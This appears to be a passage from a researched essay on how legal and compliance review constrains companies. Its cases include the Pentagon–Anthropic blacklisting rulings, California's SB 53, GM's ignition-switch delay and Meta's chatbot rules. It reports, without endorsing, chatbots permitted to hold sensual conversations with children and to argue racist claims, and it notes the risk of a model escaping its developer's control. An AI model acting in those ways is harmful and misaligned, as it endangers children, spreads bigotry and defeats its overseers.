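Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should control the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can replace a president and Congress can change a statute, but neither can remove the head of a private company. If surveillance law is too permissive, Congress should tighten it. The Cato Institute criticizes how the department treated Anthropic but agrees that Congress should set such limits.

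The department also had a practical worry. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but an officer under attack can't wait for a supplier to interpret a phrase like "autonomous warfare".

This is a strong argument against letting a company approve individual operations. It is much weaker against a company that rules out certain uses of its product in advance, because the customer can then buy from somebody else. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from.

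Critics of "all lawful uses" terms reply that the customer's own lawyers will decide which uses are lawful. The company usually can't see the use, judges seldom hear such cases, and the legal opinion may be secret. Before the 2004 revolt, while government lawyers were certifying the bulk collection of internet records, a company bound by such a term would have had no contractual reason to object. That would leave the department's lawyers as the only limit, and the official who wants to use the product can often choose which of them to ask.

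Congress could set another limit, as the department says, but has been slow to do so. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* (2026) calls lawfulness a "legal floor" that doesn't settle whether safety standards or protections for civil liberties are adequate. It also argues that companies' red lines mostly send a signal unless technical and contractual safeguards back them up.

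Contract terms that allow all lawful use may also spread. In *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of 'All Lawful Use'*, Allison-Hope and Levine (2026) write that draft rules for civilian contracts would give the US government an irrevocable licence to use AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose". They add that a company that accepts this from Washington will find it harder to refuse governments with worse laws. They want companies to apply international human rights standards instead. This would give a company a reason to refuse some lawful uses, but the standards are very broad, and its own lawyers would have to interpret them with a large contract at stake.

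### Two rulings on the blacklisting

Hegseth carried out his threat under two different statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| Statute | Court | Ruling | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence procurement law of 2010 | Federal district court in northern California | For Anthropic, 27 August | Designation set aside |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) | For the department, 2–1, 25 September | Designation in force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

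A California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. The 2010 law the Pentagon used to blacklist the company concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and the department conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its justification was a four-page memo dated three days after Hegseth announced the decision. Hegseth had also barred every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, which the statute does not authorise. This weakens the case for letting the department decide for itself what is lawful, at least when its leaders are angry. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

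The D.C. Circuit read the 2018 law more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic cannot switch off a model the department already has, but it shapes the behaviour of each new version through training, and the judges thought the department could not be expected to keep using old ones. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's terms or risk being labelled a national security threat.

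On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant a rehearing. Even if Anthropic won completely, the department would not have to buy from it again. Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reported that the department intended to finish phasing out Claude by 30 September.

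Neither ruling settles whether the two uses are safe or ought to be legal. Judge Lin had written earlier that such questions were "not for this Court to answer in this litigation". But while the D.C. Circuit's decision stands, reviewers at other AI companies have to warn their bosses that refusing a lawful government use could lose the company far more than one contract.

### Liability for unreasonable risk

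An obvious objection to this argument is that the law does much more than forbid specific acts. Under negligence law, a company must take reasonable care to avoid injuring people, even if no statute mentions its product. Product liability law can also make a company pay for injuries caused by a defective design. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother whose son had killed himself proceed with such a claim against the chatbot company Character.AI. A good lawyer therefore has to ask whether a deployment is unreasonably risky as well as whether a statute bans it.

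American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose an extra month of testing would cost an AI company $5 million and remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident causing $20 billion of damage. The expected loss is $20 million, so the company would be negligent to skip the extra testing.

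The threat of a lawsuit may not persuade the company to run the test, though. If its assets and insurance total $3 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $3 million (0.001 × $3 billion). Skipping the test saves it money on average. The larger the disaster, the smaller the share of the damage the company would pay for, so liability is least effective at deterring the largest disasters.

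Negligence law also usually applies only after someone has been hurt. A lawyer reviewing a launch can warn that the company might lose a lawsuit, and the sponsor can decide that the risk is worth taking. Selling to the armed forces may even strengthen a company's legal position. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military suppliers from many design-defect claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about. Someone whose data was bought for a surveillance system may never find out, let alone prove an injury.

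Liability law covers many ordinary dangers, such as a chatbot that harms its users, and a legal review that ignored it would be incompetent. But liability law does much less about rare catastrophes, military uses and harms that nobody can trace.

### When a promise becomes a legal duty

A company's own promises can make dangerous conduct unlawful. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers, including by breaking public commitments. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated an earlier order by misleading users about their privacy. An AI developer that says it tests every model for a certain danger and then releases one untested risks a deception charge. But a company that never made the promise can't be charged with breaking it, so this kind of enforcement can encourage companies to promise less.

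California has dealt with part of that problem by making large developers publish their promises. Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates. They must:

- publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and comply with it;
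- publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, with a summary of their risk assessments;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger;
- give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers, without retaliating against those who do.

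The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be a kind the law lists, such as a model helping somebody make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Only the state attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

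SB 53 makes some dangerous deployments unlawful for the companies it covers. If a company's framework requires a test and a manager wants to launch without it, the company's lawyer can now say that the launch would be illegal, rather than only that it would break company policy.

The company writes its own framework, and the law sets no minimum level of safety. A cautious lawyer may advise replacing "we will not release" with "we will consider whether to release", which lowers the legal risk without making the technology any safer. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The $1 million fine is small for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, which takes in that much about every 26 minutes.

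The first well-known allegation under SB 53 concerned this kind of wording. In February 2026, as Fortune reported, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the Midas Project said this rating triggered extra protections against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the protections were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident that it had complied. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and the Midas Project could not itself sue under the law.

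SB 53 would not have resolved the Pentagon dispute either. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so once again much depends on what the government's lawyers consider lawful.

### A lawsuit to stop development

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the groups rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

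That law prohibits business practices that are "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent", and California courts have held that a practice can be unfair even if no other law forbids it. The groups therefore don't need a statute that bans building powerful AI. If they won, it would be much harder to argue that the law doesn't cover the most serious risks of AI, and lawyers at these companies would have to consider in every review whether the work itself was unfair.

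Plaintiffs face serious obstacles. Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which is hard when the main harm is a disaster that has not happened. Judges may also doubt that a law written for business disputes lets them halt an industry that legislators chose to regulate mainly through disclosure. The executives' warnings about what AI might do are useful evidence that the companies knew of the danger, but they don't prove that a particular model is unsafe. Even if the suit fails, company lawyers now have a reason to tell executives to stop giving such warnings, and the public would then learn less about the risks.

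## When corporate compliance departments change conduct

A company lawyer who persuades executives to stop talking about a danger lowers the company's legal risk without reducing the danger. Scholars call a larger version of this "symbolic compliance", in which companies adopt policies, offices and procedures that show commitment to the law but don't change conduct. American law gives companies strong reasons to build compliance departments. The effects of these departments are easier to study than those of government lawyers because there are enough companies to compare.

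### What a compliance programme earns

Since 1991, U.S. federal judges have been able to lower a convicted company's fine if it had an effective compliance programme. Under *Chapter 8* of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's guidelines, which covers organisations, the judge gives the company a culpability score that starts at five points and determines how far a base fine is multiplied. An effective compliance programme takes off three points. With a base fine of $10 million and no other adjustments, that lowers the fine range from $10–20 million to $4–8 million.

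Hardly any company has received this discount. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2022), judges sentenced 4,946 organisations in thirty years and gave 11 of them credit for an effective compliance programme. Almost 90 per cent had no programme at all. The lack of one may contribute to prosecutions, as the Commission suggests, but these figures don't establish that. Many convicted organisations are small businesses, which seldom have compliance programmes anyway, and the figures exclude companies that prosecutors chose not to prosecute.

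The larger rewards come before any trial. In March 2026 the Department of Justice announced its first department-wide policy for corporate criminal cases. Prosecutors will not charge a company that discloses and remedies its misconduct and cooperates fully, unless there are aggravating factors (Mondaq, *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*). A company that narrowly misses those conditions can still get 50 to 75 per cent off the low end of the fine range and avoid an outside monitor (Paul, Weiss, *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*). The policy therefore rewards companies that look for misconduct, because they have to find it before they can disclose it.

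Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where a 1996 ruling called Caremark gave directors a duty to monitor legal risks. Shareholders can sue directors who make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting those risks to the board, or who knowingly ignore the reports. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let such a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors are much safer from these suits if they have set up a system, even one that works badly.

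### Why the reward may buy the wrong programme

These incentives work only if judges and prosecutors can recognise a good programme. Krawiec argues in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that they usually can't. An outsider can check whether a company has a code of conduct, a hotline and annual training, but not whether employees behave better because of them. This gives the company a reason to spend money on these visible measures even if they don't change conduct.

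Suppose a company faces a 5 per cent chance each year of an offence that would bring a $400 million penalty. A real compliance programme costs $10 million a year and lowers the chance to 2 per cent. A cosmetic one costs $1 million and leaves the chance at 5 per cent. The table shows the expected yearly cost of the programme and penalty combined, in millions of dollars.

| Programme | No discount | Half off for any programme | Half off for a real programme only |
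|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Cosmetic | 21 | 11 | 21 |
| Real | 18 | 14 | 14 |

Without any discount, the real programme is the cheapest choice. If judges halve the penalty for every company with a programme, the cosmetic one becomes cheapest, and the chance of an offence stays at 5 per cent. A discount can therefore be worse than none, and it helps only if somebody can tell the two programmes apart.

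Krawiec also reviews studies of codes of conduct and similar measures and finds little evidence that these measures deter misconduct. She suspects they serve mostly as window-dressing. She adds that compliance lawyers and consultants gain when the law rewards elaborate programmes, and that they help decide what counts as a good programme.

Her argument is strongest where officials check only a programme's formal features. Sentencing judges, at least, have given credit to only 11 programmes. The Justice Department has also told prosecutors for years to ask whether a programme has enough money and authority, and whether it works in practice. But prosecutors see only programmes that have already failed once, and they make most of these judgements in private negotiations, so outsiders cannot check how often they accept a cosmetic programme.

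### How a policy becomes evidence

The sociologist Lauren Edelman thought that companies do more than fool the courts. In her account they gradually teach judges what compliance means. She called this legal endogeneity, because the law takes its content from the organisations it is supposed to govern. Using employment discrimination as her main case, she described a process that runs roughly as follows:

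1. Congress passes a vague law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination at work but says little about what an employer has to do to prevent it.
2. Employers create anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and formal evaluations to show that they take the law seriously.
3. Personnel managers and lawyers recommend these measures to one another until every respectable employer has them.
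4. Employers' lawyers cite the measures in court, and employees' lawyers often fail to challenge them.
5. Judges start to treat the measures as evidence that the employer did not discriminate.
6. Employers learn that a policy protects them in court whether or not it works.

In 1998 the US Supreme Court gave employers a defence to some claims of harassment by supervisors. The employer must have taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and the employee must have unreasonably failed to use the procedures provided. A judge who looks closely will ask whether complaints led to action, but a less careful one may accept a written policy as enough.

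To test the theory, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, in *When organizations rule* (2011), drew a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They recorded whether the judge mentioned a measure such as a grievance procedure, whether the judge treated it as relevant, and whether the judge deferred to it. Deference meant inferring from the measure's existence that the employer had not discriminated, without examining whether the measure was adequate. Deference became more common over the period. Judges deferred most when the employee had little power and when the legal claim depended on features of the organisation that nobody could observe directly.

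In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2015), Krieger, Best and Edelman studied which side won in the same opinions. They used a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature of a case changes the odds of an outcome, and found that employers were much more likely to win when the judge deferred uncritically.

This fits Edelman's theory, but a judge who had already decided for the employer might cite its grievance procedure only as an extra reason. The deference would then result from the employer's victory rather than cause it. Some employers with good procedures may also have discriminated less and deserved to win. And most disputes end without a written opinion, so the sample provides little evidence about complaints that companies resolved fairly through their own procedures. The trend over time is harder to explain in these ways, although the data end in 1999.

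Edelman did not think symbolic measures are always empty. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review essay on her 2016 book, calls for research into when they might work. Whether they do may depend partly on the people who run them.

### Cops, counsel and entrepreneurs

Nelson and Nielsen's *Cops, Counsel, and Entrepreneurs* (2000) starts with how in-house lawyers describe their own job. It identifies three roles, based on long interviews with lawyers and managers at large companies. Suppose a sales director wants to offer customers a rebate that might break competition law. A cop tells her only whether it is legal. A counsel also tells her that it will annoy the company's largest distributor and suggests another design. An entrepreneur starts from her sales target and treats the law as one more way to reach it.

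About half of the 42 lawyers in the study acted mainly as counsel, a third as entrepreneurs and only a sixth as cops. These shares are rough because, as Nelson and Nielsen note, the same lawyer may change roles depending on the circumstances. Nelson and Nielsen saw the entrepreneur as a fairly new figure. Many of the lawyers worried that managers might see them as obstacles, and they played down their power to stop things. Their worry was reasonable, because managers can avoid a strict lawyer just as a president can avoid OLC.

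Sung Hui Kim, a law professor, drew on social psychology in *The Banality of Fraud* (2005) to explain why inside counsel go along with misconduct without thinking of themselves as dishonest. She describes three pressures on them:

- As employees, they tend to obey. If the chief executive has approved a doubtful transaction, a lawyer can tell herself that the responsibility is his.
- As loyal agents, they come to see the facts as their client does. An ambiguous accounting rule really does seem to allow what the company needs.
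- As members of a team, they conform. If five colleagues in the meeting look comfortable, the lawyer doubts her own alarm.

None of this requires a bribe or even a conscious choice, so teaching lawyers the ethics rules is unlikely to fix it. But Kim's evidence comes mostly from laboratory experiments on people who had just met and from corporate scandals, which leave out lawyers who quietly stopped something. Her account therefore explains how lawyers fail better than it predicts how often they do.

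Ben Heineman, a former general counsel of General Electric, is more hopeful. In *The Inside Counsel Revolution*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, he argues that companies should combine high performance with high integrity, and that in-house lawyers' growing power and prestige help them insist on both. A general counsel whom the chief executive listens to can stop more than an outsider can, but she also has more to lose by using that influence.

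Research on insider trading offers a cleaner test, because a lawyer's approval is easy to observe and the stock market provides a measure of the result. Alan Jagolinzer, David Larcker and Daniel Taylor (2011) compared companies' policies on when executives may trade the company's shares. Executives made markedly smaller profits where the general counsel had to approve each trade in advance. Companies that choose such a rule may be more careful in other ways too, but the general counsel in this study had a specific power to refuse trades, and automatic approval would not have affected profits.

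### Which measures changed workforces

Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) made the best-known comparison of compliance measures, in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* They combined federal staffing reports filed by 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002 with a survey of when each workplace had adopted which diversity measures. They then compared the mix of managers at each workplace before and after it adopted a measure, adjusting for the economy, the industry and other changes.

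Making somebody responsible for results worked best. After an employer set up a diversity committee, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by 19 per cent, a black woman by 27 per cent and a black man by 12 per cent. Full-time diversity staff raised the same odds by 11, 13 and 14 per cent respectively. These effects are moderate. A 19 per cent rise in the odds would take white women's share of management jobs from 20 per cent to about 23 per cent.

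Diversity training did little for most groups, and the odds for black women fell by 7 per cent after employers introduced it. Mentoring helped black women considerably. Training and mentoring both worked better where a committee or staff member was responsible for progress.

The effects were also stronger at federal contractors, which had to write affirmative action plans that the government could review. President Trump revoked the order that imposed those requirements in January 2025, so employers no longer work under the rules Kalev and her colleagues studied.

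An employer may set up a committee in the same year that a new chief executive decides to promote more women, and the study can't fully separate their effects. But that would hardly explain why training, which is cheap and popular, did so much worse than the measure that gave someone responsibility.

Dobbin and Kalev (2019) used the same kind of data to study harassment programmes in about 800 companies. After companies trained managers how to intervene, they had more women in management. The number of women managers from some groups fell after companies introduced formal grievance procedures, which the researchers attribute partly to retaliation against people who complained. Judges had learned to defer to measures such as grievance procedures.

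### When self-policing firms keep their promises

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel asked when a company's promise to police itself changes its conduct. They studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency offered to reduce penalties for companies that audited themselves, reported their own violations and promised to correct them. Short and Toffel compared the later records of plants that had made this commitment with those of similar plants that had not.

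Some plants did improve. A plant was more likely to keep its promise if inspectors watched it and its competitors closely, and less likely if it had signed up under an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor records were the least likely to follow through.

Self-policing worked best where inspectors visited often and worst at the plants that needed it most, which weakens the case for replacing outside enforcement with internal review. The finding about threats is less obvious. Perhaps managers who volunteer believe in the promise, while those who sign to avoid a penalty consider the matter closed once they sign. Or regulators may threaten the plants they already distrust, although the analysis accounted for past compliance.

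Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) found similar evidence about hotlines in records of more than a million internal reports that employees of American public companies had made through one supplier's system. Companies whose employees used the system more had fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them over the next three years. Nearly all the companies had a hotline, so having one could not explain the difference. An absence of complaints may mean that employees don't trust the system.

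### Two accounts of privacy officers

Researchers who studied privacy departments reached nearly opposite conclusions. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed nine chief privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. The officers had access to top executives and took part in decisions about new products. They talked more about what customers would expect than about following rules, and this concern led them to object to lawful uses of data.

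Bamberger and Mulligan credit two outside pressures. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish unfair or deceptive practices without having defined them in advance, so executives needed someone who could guess what it would do next. State laws also began requiring companies to tell customers about data breaches, which made failures public and expensive. Edelman had argued that vague law lets companies decide what compliance means, but here it made the in-house expert more powerful, because nobody could be sure when a regulator might disagree with the company.

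For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Ari Waldman interviewed engineers, designers, lawyers and privacy staff at technology companies. Many engineers thought privacy meant giving users notice or encrypting data. They seldom dealt with the privacy office, and some made design choices about personal data without consulting it. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), Waldman applied Edelman's theory directly. Companies produced impact assessments, audit reports and training records, and offered this paperwork to regulators as evidence that they protected privacy.

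Both accounts may be accurate, since a privacy officer can meet with the chief executive every week while an engineer at the same company has never heard of her. Bamberger and Mulligan chose leaders in the field and relied on those leaders' descriptions of their own influence, so their account probably overstates the influence of privacy officers at the average company. Waldman's interviewees were not a random sample either, and an engineer may not know that the privacy office stopped a feature before it reached his team. Neither study counted products that changed after a privacy review, which would be the most direct evidence.

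### What General Motors' lawyers knew

From 2002 General Motors (GM) sold small cars, including the Saturn Ion and the Chevrolet Cobalt, with an ignition switch that a driver's knee could turn off. The engine, power steering and power brakes then cut out, and the airbags might not open in a crash. GM had acknowledged 15 deaths by 2015, but the fund it set up for victims eventually accepted 124 death claims.

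The most reliable account is the statement of facts that GM admitted to avoid trial, which accompanies the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Verified Complaint* (2015). The engineer in charge approved the ignition switch although it turned more easily than GM's specification allowed. When drivers complained, other engineers classed the stalling as an inconvenience because they did not realise that it also disabled the airbags. They rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. In 2006 the first engineer had the switch strengthened for new cars but kept the old part number, which later misled colleagues trying to work out why only older cars failed.

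The company's lawyers noticed the pattern through lawsuits over crashes in which the airbags had stayed shut.

| Date | What the lawyers learned or did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2011 | Some realised that several crashes involved an "anomaly" in the ignition switch | GM settled a case over a death in Tennessee |
| July 2011 | They took the unusual step of calling a meeting with GM's product investigators | One investigator took the case and made little progress by March 2012 |
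| Spring 2012 | The senior safety lawyer heard that engineers had traced the airbag failures to the switch, and asked a vice-president to push the inquiry forward | Staff held meetings about the best repair |
| July 2012 | A newly hired lawyer asked why GM had not recalled the car | Colleagues answered that the engineers were working on it |
| May 2013 | After a victim's lawyer exposed the 2006 change, the safety lawyer hired an outside expert | GM's own investigator put his work on hold |
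| August 2013 | GM settled that victim's case for $5 million | The formal recall process began in November |

GM announced the recall on 7 February 2014. The law required the company to report a safety defect within five working days of identifying it, and GM missed that deadline by about 20 months. During that delay, in June 2013, a 23-year-old man died in Quebec when his Cobalt hit trees and the airbag didn't open.

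### Why the warning stopped in the legal department

Only a committee of three vice-presidents could order a recall, but the legal department had some power because one of its members sat on the three-person panel that decided whether a suspected defect should go forward to the next stage. The investigators were supposed to bring the matter to that panel, but did not do so for more than two years after the first meeting with the lawyers. The lawyers asked repeatedly, but did not take the matter to the vice-presidents themselves.

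The lawyers also did not tell their own boss, Michael Millikin, the general counsel. Outside law firms warned the company four times between October 2010 and April 2013 that juries might award punitive damages, the extra sums that punish outrageous conduct. Millikin said at a U.S. Senate hearing in July 2014 that he had first heard of the defect that February (*Senate Hearing 113-715*). The board had not heard about the warnings either. When Senator Claire McCaskill asked how Millikin still had his job, the chief executive, Mary Barra, answered that he had a system in place and that senior lawyers had failed to use it. Millikin's written statement, *Testimony of Michael P. Millikin*, said that those lawyers "didn't do their jobs".

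Settling the lawsuits probably made it easier for GM to stay silent about the defect. In 2013 Philip Holladay, one of GM's outside lawyers, warned that a jury would punish the company for knowing about the defect for nine years and doing nothing. "This case needs to be settled," he wrote, according to Insurance Journal (2014). Those nine years were also a reason to recall the cars at once. But a settlement ended the case, and GM's lawyers had a procedure for settling, with a committee and a budget, but no comparable procedure for forcing a recall.

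GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out what went wrong. His team interviewed more than 230 people and collected 41 million documents in under three months. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) found no deliberate choice to trade lives for money. It described a company in which no one took responsibility for a problem that everyone was responsible for. Valukas wrote that the ignition switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees" (quoted in NAFUSA, *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report*, 2014), yet he could hardly identify anyone who had made a decision. CEO Mary Barra told him about the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan and then does nothing. GM dismissed 15 employees, including a senior product-liability lawyer.

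He also found that a Wisconsin state trooper had worked out the link between the switch and the airbags in February 2007, after a crash that killed two teenagers. The trooper's report was in the legal department's files. After a paralegal sent a copy to the federal safety regulator, no one in the department opened the report for seven years.

*A Failure to Start*, an article for in-house lawyers in ACC Docket, defends some of GM's lawyers. It argues that a pattern is easy to see in hindsight. If yearly claims about the ignition went 3, 5, 7, 8, 8, 10, 12 (invented figures), while claims about every other part also rose gradually, only a statistician might notice. Some of the lawyers did not think spotting trends was part of their job, and no written policy assigned it to them. Junior lawyers were also afraid of raising a false alarm during the company's bankruptcy.

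This is a good defence for the years before 2011. It doesn't cover the 20 months after spring 2012, when the senior safety lawyer had the engineers' explanation and no longer needed to infer anything from a trend. The author accepts that GM's lawyers were reluctant to escalate their concerns, and thinks Valukas may have been too lenient with the senior lawyers, who had lost touch with their juniors.

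The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, doubted the investigation itself. Valukas chaired Jenner & Block, a law firm that already worked for GM. The group wrote to him that his report amounted to "a corporate defense against criminal charges" and accused him of leaving out documents in which top managers treated stalling as a safety defect.

He and two colleagues then represented GM in its 2015 agreement with prosecutors, which postponed the criminal charges for three years in return for $900 million. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York gave the "swift and robust internal investigation" as one reason for leniency. The investigation produced facts that embarrassed the company, and 15 people lost their jobs as a result. It also earned GM the kind of reward that Krawiec had worried about. Prosecutors charged no individuals, and a judge dismissed the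 case against the company in 2018.

In 2015 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim by GM's shareholders that the board had failed to monitor safety. GM had a system for reporting risks to the board, and the judge held that the lack of a better one did not amount to bad faith.

Millikin told the senators that he now had to review every case involving a death or serious injury before anyone settled it or took it to trial, whatever the sum. He said each case had to come with a list of unresolved engineering questions. This attaches the safety warning to the one procedure the lawyers had always followed. Senator Roy Blunt asked whether anything would trigger such a review before somebody was badly hurt. Millikin said he had made other changes to bring cases to him more regularly, but he did not describe them.

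## The record of internal review at AI developers

General Motors' lawyers learned about the ignition switch from lawsuits over crashes that had already happened. AI developers usually review a product before they release it, when an objection could still prevent harm. Some of the objections on public record led to changes in a product, and others did not. The people who raised them were often policy or safety staff rather than lawyers.

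### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's rules for its chatbots allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Staff and contractors used the rules, which ran to more than 200 pages, to build and train the bots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

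The document allowed a bot to praise a child's looks but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. So someone had considered the subject and still allowed far too much. The reviewers may simply have been careless, since a lawyer who has to clear 200 pages may read the rules closely and skim the examples.

Meta said in its defence that its policies already banned sexual role play between adults and minors. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *An internal Meta AI document said chatbots could have 'sensual' conversations*, the company described the "hundreds of examples, notes, and annotations" as separate from those policies. This isn't very convincing. A contractor judging a chatbot's answer will probably look for the closest example, so the examples matter at least as much as the policy.

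Meta removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said such conversations should never have been allowed. He also said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had asked about. One of them let a bot write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

Some Meta staff had objected to romantic chatbots much earlier. Their messages became public because New Mexico's attorney general obtained them in a lawsuit against the company. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to create underage romantic characters for adults, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that they should push to block such characters. The messages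 show that safety staff made recommendations, which senior managers could accept or reject.

The staff seem to have won part of the argument. A message from February 2024 reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, also opposed romantic chats between adults and underage characters, and wanted to keep sexually explicit conversations away from at least the younger teenagers. But in April 2025 the Wall Street Journal still found overtly sexualised underage characters on Meta's platforms, so the company had not enforced even the limits its chief executive apparently supported.

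The staff lost the argument over parental controls. In March 2024 one employee wrote that they had "pushed hard" for a way to let parents turn the chatbots off. Managers in the AI group had refused and said that the decision was Zuckerberg's. Stone accused the attorney general of cherry-picking documents, and the filing contains nothing that Zuckerberg wrote. But Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, also thought the company's approach unwise, which suggests that even senior reviewers could not veto it.

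Meta changed course in stages after the Reuters report. Later that August it said it would train its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers. In October it announced controls that would let parents switch off one-to-one chats with AI characters. In January 2026 it removed teenagers' access to AI companions until it had built a new version, which went further than the staff had asked 22 months earlier. These changes were probably due mostly to pressure from journalists, members of Congress and the New Mexico lawsuit.

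In March 2026 the jury in that lawsuit found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and ordered it to pay $375 million, or $5,000 for each violation, as Fortune (2026) reported. But the trial was about child safety on Meta's platforms in general, so the verdict is not a ruling on the chatbot rules or on the lawyers who approved them.

### Why Meta automated its risk reviews

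Other reviewers at Meta did have something close to a veto. Until 2025, the company could not release new features to billions of users before staff had assessed the risks to privacy, to children and from harmful content. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reports that former and current employees traced the privacy reviews to the company's 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission. According to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, the $5 billion settlement of 2019 added stricter privacy controls and independent audits every other year until 2039.

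Internal documents that Allyn and Bond obtained set out a plan to automate up to 90 per cent of risk assessments. Under the new process:

1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. In most cases an AI system answers at once, with a list of risks and requirements.
3. The product team confirms that it has met the requirements and launches.
4. People review a project if it involves new risks or the team asks for their opinion.

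Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, said automation would "simplify decision-making", and the company argued that it would let experts concentrate on new and difficult questions. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that a company wanting both speed and quality would need more AI, as long as people checked it. These arguments are reasonable, since human review did not stop the chatbot rules, and a reviewer who spends her week on identical changes to a settings menu has less time for a chatbot aimed at teenagers.

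The weakness is that the product teams under review supply the facts. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not mainly judge them on privacy. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. A team that overlooks a danger will leave it out of the questionnaire, and the AI system may then have no way to detect it. The CIA had similar control over the facts when it told OLC's lawyers what its interrogation techniques would do.

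Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and audit them afterwards. But Allyn and Bond's documents showed that it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people. Audits also have limits. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Meta carries out 20,000 reviews a year and automates 18,000 of them, and that the questionnaire misses a serious problem in 1 per cent of the automated reviews, which leads to 180 bad launches. If auditors check a random 5 per cent of the automated decisions, they will look at about nine of the 180, and only after launch. Targeted audits could catch more, but they would need people who understand how products go wrong.

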